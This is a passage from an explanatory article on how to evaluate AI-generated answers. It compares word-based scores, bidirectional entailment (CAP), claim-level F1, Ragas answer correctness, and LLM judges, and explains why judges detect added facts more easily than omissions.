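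*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) examined scores for translations from English into German. One score, built as a check, used only the English source text, not the translation. Across all translations, its correlation with human ratings was 0.26, higher than BERTScore's 0.20. Among translations of the same sentence, its correlation fell to zero, while BERTScore's was 0.23.

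Brabant suspects that a milder version of this problem affected one of the tested scores. That score measured whether the system had found the right passages, not whether the answer was good, yet it correlated with the ratings of the answers at close to 0.7. A direct count of how many of the right words the system had found correlated at only 0.35. The first score may have picked up how easy it was to extract an answer from the passages, or how easy the question was.

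To fix this, the evaluator can collect answers from at least two systems and compare them within each question. With two systems, the evaluator subtracts B's human rating from A's for every question, does the same with the similarity scores, and checks whether the two sets of differences correlate. In the small example, every difference in the scores is zero, so the failure is obvious. Dilanni and Deutsch recommend pooling the differences over all questions. Averaging separate correlations for each question is less reliable, because correlations based on only a few answers are very unstable.

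*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compared 12 ways of correlating scores with human ratings, using six datasets and 32 scores. Overall, ordinary correlations across all answers worked best for evaluating scores. But differences in question difficulty can still affect these correlations, so it is safer to report the comparison within questions as well.

Adding a second system doubles the number of answers to label, and that system has to resemble the ones the score will later compare. If the two systems answered most questions equally well, the test would also reveal little, because there would be few differences in quality to test the score on.

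### What simple scores have in their favour

In Brabant's study, METEOR, a word-based score from 2005, correlated "surprisingly well" with the human ratings, which is a reason not to dismiss such scores altogether. Other results lend some support. On the eight-class benchmark, METEOR was the only baseline that ranked true additions above incomplete answers clearly more often than chance. Token recall nearly matched GPT-4 in Adlakha and colleagues' study, and chrF ranked systems well when the answers were mostly names.

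These scores also cost almost nothing to compute, give the same result every time, and let anyone see which words produced them. A team that runs the same few hundred questions after every change to its system may reasonably use such a score to spot large drops in quality, then have people read the answers that changed most.

However, Brabant's result is not strong evidence that METEOR can be used to judge answers. The study had only one system, so its METEOR scores may also reflect how difficult the questions were. With 96 answers, even a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.64. METEOR also scored true additions above false ones in only 36% of pairs on the eight-class benchmark.

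Brabant points out that a test with one system can still rule scores out. A score that correlates poorly with the human ratings isn't measuring what those ratings measure, so a small test can eliminate unsuitable scores before anyone pays for more labels, as long as the sample includes both good and bad answers. A score that passes, whether METEOR or a model judge, still needs the comparison within questions and the check on neighbouring categories.

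## Scores that check direction or single claims, and model judges

Cosine similarity and token F1 give the same number whichever text comes first, so they can't show which of two answers contains more information. Some newer methods can, because they test whether one answer follows from the other or compare the two answers claim by claim. Others leave the whole comparison to a language model.

### Entailment in both directions

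One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Nitrogen makes up about 78% of dry air" entails "Dry air contains nitrogen", but not the other way round. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two statements in order and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The three probabilities add up to 1.

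Running the model in both directions separates omissions from additions:

| Generated answer | Does the reference entail it? | Does it entail the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| Incomplete | Yes | No |
| Correct, with an addition | No | Yes |
| Incomplete, with an addition | No | No |
| Contradictory | Contradiction | Contradiction |

A correct answer that differs from the reference, such as three other European cities, also gets "no" twice, which is the same result as an answer with two faults.

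Yotkova and colleagues combine the two directions into one score, Context-Aware Precision (CAP). A small language model first joins the question to each answer to make a full statement, because "Nitrogen and oxygen" alone is neither true nor false. The score for one direction is

*D*(*a* → *b*) = P(entailment) + 0.3 × P(neutral),

and the two directions combine as

CAP = 0.85 × *D*(reference → answer) + 0.15 × *D*(answer → reference).

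Suppose the NLI model were always right and completely certain. An incomplete answer would score 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895, and one with a true addition would score 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. The table compares such ideal scores with the averages for the 1,638 benchmark answers that people labelled:

| Category | Ideal CAP | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.000 | 0.87 |
| Incomplete | 0.895 | 0.78 |
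| True addition | 0.405 | 0.50 |
| False addition | 0.405 if the model sees it as neutral, 0.150 if it detects a contradiction | 0.38 |
| Different but correct | 0.300 | 0.32 |
| Contradictory | 0.000 | 0.04 |

On the full test set, CAP put 77.7% of answer pairs in the right order, compared with 61.1% for COMET, the best of the older scores. But it ranked true additions above incomplete answers in only 16% of pairs. The formula explains why. If *w* is the weight on the first direction and *n* the credit for "neutral", the ideal score of an incomplete answer exceeds that of an answer with an addition by

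(2*w* − 1)(1 − *n*).

This is positive whenever *w* is above 0.5, and with CAP's weights it is 0.49. An evaluator who prefers short answers to padded ones may accept that order, and others can lower *w*. On the examples used for tuning, weighting both directions equally reduced pairwise accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.2%. Reporting the two directions separately is better still, because each fault then shows up in its own score.

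CAP ranked true additions above false ones in 69% of pairs, a higher share than any of the older scores, but it is still a weak basis for judging a single answer. For example, the reference answer about air accounts for 99% of air, so it doesn't contradict an answer that adds 1% methane. An NLI model can reject that addition only if it has learned something about methane.

The low scores for good additions and for different but correct answers make average CAP misleading for comparing real chatbots. According to the human labels, GPT-4o's answers were much better than Gemini's, but their average CAP scores make them look equally good. Yotkova and colleagues publish the average CAP score for each class and model. Weighting those averages by the number of answers in each class gives an overall CAP of 0.53 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for both Gemini and Qwen. GPT-4o gave 448 answers that were different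 but correct or had true additions, and these averaged well under 0.5, while Gemini's 251 incomplete answers averaged 0.49.

The step that turns answers into statements can also fail. When a question began with some background, people judged 33% of the resulting statements to be badly formed or corrupted, and another 10% to have changed the meaning. Questions that asked the reader to complete a sentence caused almost no such errors.

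### Entailment in one direction

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, test only whether the generated answer entails the reference, not the reverse. They give the model the question along with both answers, and add a second signal, whether the reference appears word for word in the generated answer. A formula fitted on separate questions turns the two signals into a verdict of correct or incorrect.

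They tested this on 3,000 answers from five chatbots, each of which three people had marked as matching the reference or not:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 28.5% |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.5 | 48.8% |
| BEM | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% |
| Entailment plus word match | 84.5% |

The abstract gives 89.9% for the new method, but the results table gives 84.5%. Based on the published figures, people seem to have accepted about 73% of the answers, so a method that accepted every answer would have agreed with them about 73% of the time. Matching GPT-4o with a far smaller model is still useful for anyone grading millions of answers.

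Checking only whether an answer entails the reference can't identify the type of fault. "Nitrogen and oxygen" fails because it leaves out the shares, and the swapped answer fails too. The argon and methane answers both pass because each contains everything in the reference. Balamurali and Cheng acknowledge that the method misses subtleties such as partially correct answers.

### Counting shared, added and missing claims

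Claim-based scores break both answers into single claims and sort the claims into three groups. Claims in both answers are *true positives* (TP), claims only in the generated answer are *false positives* (FP), and claims only in the reference are *false negatives* (FN). The score is

claim F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)).

This is the same formula as token F1, with claims in place of words. The reference answer about air makes four claims: that nitrogen is one of the two gases, that oxygen is the other, and what share each has. Counting "argon, about 1%" as one claim gives these results:

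| Generated answer | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Claim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adds argon (true) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Adds methane (false) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Nitrogen and oxygen | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Swaps the shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Claim F1 ranks the paraphrase first and the swapped answer last, the reverse of their order under token F1. Against the ranking by Yotkova and colleagues, claim F1 orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, while token F1 orders only one correctly. Claim F1 ties the two additions and ranks the methane answer above the incomplete one. An ideal CAP that labeled the methane claim neutral would also get eight pairs right, but the only pair it reversed would be the true addition and the incomplete answer.

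As with token F1, reporting precision and recall separately helps to tell omissions from additions. For example, in the answer "Nitrogen and oxygen, plus methane at about 1%", the omissions lower recall to 0.50 and the added methane lowers precision to 0.67.

Neither number distinguishes the argon claim from the methane claim, because any claim missing from the reference counts as a "false positive", even if it is true. The evaluator still has to check the extra claims and count the true and false ones separately. The score also depends on how finely the program splits the text into claims. Counting argon and its share as two claims would lower the score from 0.89 to 0.80.

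### Answer correctness in Ragas

Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating systems that search before they answer, includes a score called "answer correctness". In the 2024 version that Roychowdhury and colleagues examined for telecoms questions, this score was 0.75 times claim F1 plus 0.25 times the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the system's answer and the reference answer. Library defaults can change, so it helps to check the weights in the version used and report them with the results.

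The similarity part brings back some of the problems that counting claims had solved. Suppose the swapped answer has a cosine of 0.95 with the reference and the incomplete answer has 0.80. Their claim F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.67, but their combined scores are 0.61 and 0.70, so the gap shrinks by almost half. The combined score also depends on the encoder. If one encoder gives cosines 0.3 higher than another, every combined score rises by about 0.08.

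Roychowdhury and colleagues changed the library's code to show its intermediate steps. They found that the language model sometimes put statements in the wrong group, included irrelevant ones or left out relevant ones. The results still agreed fairly well with experts. Among answers from one version of their system, 87% of those with a claim F1 above 0.7 were correct and 72% of those below 0.3 were wrong, so a low score was less reliable than a high one.

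### Finding missing content automatically

Claim recall needs a reference answer. When there is only a set of source texts, a program has to work out for itself what the answer should have included. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of doing this:

- The entailment method splits the answer and the sources into claims, discards irrelevant ones, and checks which source claims the answer entails.
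- The question method writes questions about the content, answers each from the sources and from the generated answer, and compares the results.
- The end-to-end method gives everything to a language model and asks it to list what the answer covers and what it misses.

In each case the score is the number of covered claims divided by the number of covered and missing claims.

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on texts that contradict each other. They knew whether each response drew on one text, both or neither, and checked whether each score was consistent with that. The simplest method, end-to-end, did best, reaching 0.85 with its best model, compared with 0.81 for the question method. The question method's results varied much less between models, and it did better than the end-to-end method for three of the five models on the dataset with longer texts.

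The entailment method came last on both datasets. It compares claims in isolation, without the context that gives them their meaning. It also takes a lot of computation, needing 1,470 comparisons when the answer has 10 claims and the sources have 30.

These tests show whether a score is consistent with a known gap, not whether the program names the right missing facts. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. For the same model's answers to Reddit questions, the question method averaged 0.71 and the end-to-end method 0.83, probably because the question method splits the sources into more facts.

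### Model judges that accept or reject

A model judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Current models do this well. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model labelled answers this way and 11 people checked a sample. They agreed with the model on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations.

That figure applies to the decision to accept or reject an answer. A model judge can match people's decisions without identifying why an answer failed or detecting a false aside in an accepted one.

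A judge's own knowledge can both help and hurt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) discusses "knowledge-driven failures" and says a judge should ideally base its verdict on the reference it receives. That is the right rule for the core answer, but a judge that relied only on the reference could not tell whether an addition is true, as in the argon and methane examples. It is safer to use two prompts, one to compare the core answer with the reference and one to check whether the additions are true, preferably with a search tool.

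Yotkova and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model judges were biased by an answer's length and by the order in which answers appeared. A judge that favours long answers would make the opposite mistake from token F1 by rewarding padding instead of penalising it. An evaluator can test for this by adding a few true but useless sentences to correct answers and grading them again. If the judge's instructions treat such padding as harmless, the verdicts shouldn't change.

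### Why judges miss omissions

Asking for more categories doesn't guarantee that a judge will recognise them. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges to label answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and told them what to list before deciding. On 200 questions with several parts, each incomplete answer covered only half the parts. This is how often the judges recognised those answers as partial:

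| What the judge does first | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the answer's claims and checks them against the reference | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Applies a rubric that mentions completeness | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Lists the claims of both | 80% | 61% | 52% |
| Lists the reference's claims and looks for them in the answer | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |

The first method fails because the judge checks only the claims in the answer. Given "Nitrogen and oxygen", it lists two claims and finds both in the reference. When the judge lists the claims in the reference instead, the list includes the two gases' shares, and their absence from the answer is obvious.

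Newer models may do better than these three, but the choice of list mattered more here than the choice of judge, since the weakest judge with the right list beat the strongest with the wrong one. Listing the reference's claims used only 28–29% more tokens than the rubric. Listing both sets of claims used over 70% more and worked less well, so two separate checks may be better than one prompt that combines them.

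Zhang's test was easy in one respect, because the complete answers were exact copies of the reference. When language models wrote the answers, the judge that listed the reference's claims marked most of the answers meant to be complete as incomplete. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand, less strictly, and on these the first method did slightly better than the rubric. A judge that checks every claim in the reference will also require any details there that the question doesn't call for, so it should receive a list of only the required items.

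Omissions are much harder to find when nobody supplies such a list. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on medical notes that summarise a consultation. They copied accurate notes, then removed a fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. The judge read the transcript and scored both versions. Across eight prompt designs, it scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, and in 50–63% when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

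In practice a judge sees only one version, so what matters is how often it flags flawed notes compared with perfect ones:

| Task for the judge | Flags notes with an omission | Flags perfect notes |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything supported? Yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Is everything supported, and is the note complete? Yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| The same two questions, scored from 0 to 10 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
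| List the facts in the transcript, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Mentioning completeness made the judge flag far more notes, both flawed and perfect, but barely improved its ability to tell them apart. Listing the facts first helped, although both versions that did this still missed most omissions. Fox and colleagues set the flagging rules for those two versions after seeing results, so the figures may slightly overstate their performance. On consultations held out for testing, the version with separate steps caught 20.6% of omissions and flagged 2.1% of perfect notes.

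The first three judges in the table also had to answer without extended reasoning, to reflect what developers can usually afford. A Gemini model that used extended reasoning caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it too was much better at spotting added or altered facts.

A short answer with a short reference is easier to judge than a medical note, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. People don't seem to share the model judges' weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught only between a quarter and a third of planted errors, but caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate.

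How well a judge catches false additions depends on what it can compare them with. The judges in the main test had the transcript, which made invented facts easier to spot. Fox and colleagues also gave one judge 300 clinical texts without any source, about half of which contained an error that physicians had identified. It caught 51% of the errors at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts. A judge that has only the reference answer to check the claim about methane is closer to this second situation.

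### How well judges name the fault

A model judge can also describe what is wrong in its own words. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) collected 297 faulty outputs from tasks such as question answering, translation and arithmetic. People wrote down the main problem with each output, and several models did the same. Another model then decided whether each model's description matched the human one. GPT-4o's descriptions matched 66% of the time, and those from the best open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, matched 69% of the time. The smallest model's descriptions matched 31% of the time. All of these models are now old.

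Some mismatches were matters of interpretation. In one case, the person wrote that the system had hit its length limit, while GPT-4o described the answer as incomplete. Both were right, since the length limit had caused the incomplete answer. Other explanations were illogical, such as that a required phrase was missing because of extra text.

The judge then sorted the problems into types and counted them, but agreed much less with people on this task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's groups scored about 0.14, compared with 0.73 on artificial data in which the problems fell into clear types from the start. The counts in such a report are therefore a poor substitute for counting incomplete answers or false additions in a labelled sample.

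Chirkova and colleagues found that model judges also tended to report problems in correct outputs, and that GPT-4o, when allowed to list several problems, usually listed three regardless of how many there were. They therefore ran the judge only on outputs that had already failed another test. This works well for wrong answers, but the methane answer will never reach the judge if the first test ignores additions.

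The descriptions are still useful for finding unexpected problems. On one set of questions about dates, the judge's descriptions indicated that the scoring program was rejecting correct responses because they gave the date as well as the letter of the right option. Changing the prompts in response to such descriptions raised the score from 4% to 62%, partly by fixing the format of the answers.

### What people still need to label

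People should at least check the list of required items, even if a model drafts it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models review answer keys with planted mistakes. The models spotted wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. Among 43,227 scored items from a working system, model-written keys had about ten times as many omissions as false inclusions. Every automatic check that uses a key will miss the items the key omits. For specialised questions, the reviewer also has to know the source.

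People also need to label a sample of real answers by category to measure how often the automatic method catches each fault and how often it raises false alarms. Fox and colleagues found that none of the thresholds from their benchmark carried over to notes from commercial products. With 200 incomplete answers, an evaluator can measure a detection rate of about 25% to within roughly six percentage points.

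Those two rates make it possible to correct a total. If a method flags a share *r* of all answers, catches a share *d* of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the estimated share of faulty answers is

(*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If the method that checks facts in separate steps (*d* = 24.6%, *f* = 2.7%) flags 8% of a new set, the estimate is (8 − 2.7) / (24.6 − 2.7), or about 24%, three times the raw figure. The correction is much less stable for a weak judge. If the yes-or-no judge that was asked about completeness (*d* = 40.3%, *f* = 31.8%) flags 35% of the set, the estimate is 38%. If its true false-alarm rate were two points higher, the estimate would fall from 38% to 18%. The same change would lower the first method's estimate from 24% to 17%.

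A person needs to check additions that could harm someone, since neither the reference nor the judge's memory is a reliable source. After that, an expert's time is probably best spent on answers where two automatic methods disagree. Fox and colleagues gave a physician ten notes on which the separate-step method and the best ordinary judge had reached opposite conclusions, without saying which conclusion came from which method. The physician agreed with the separate-step method on all ten.
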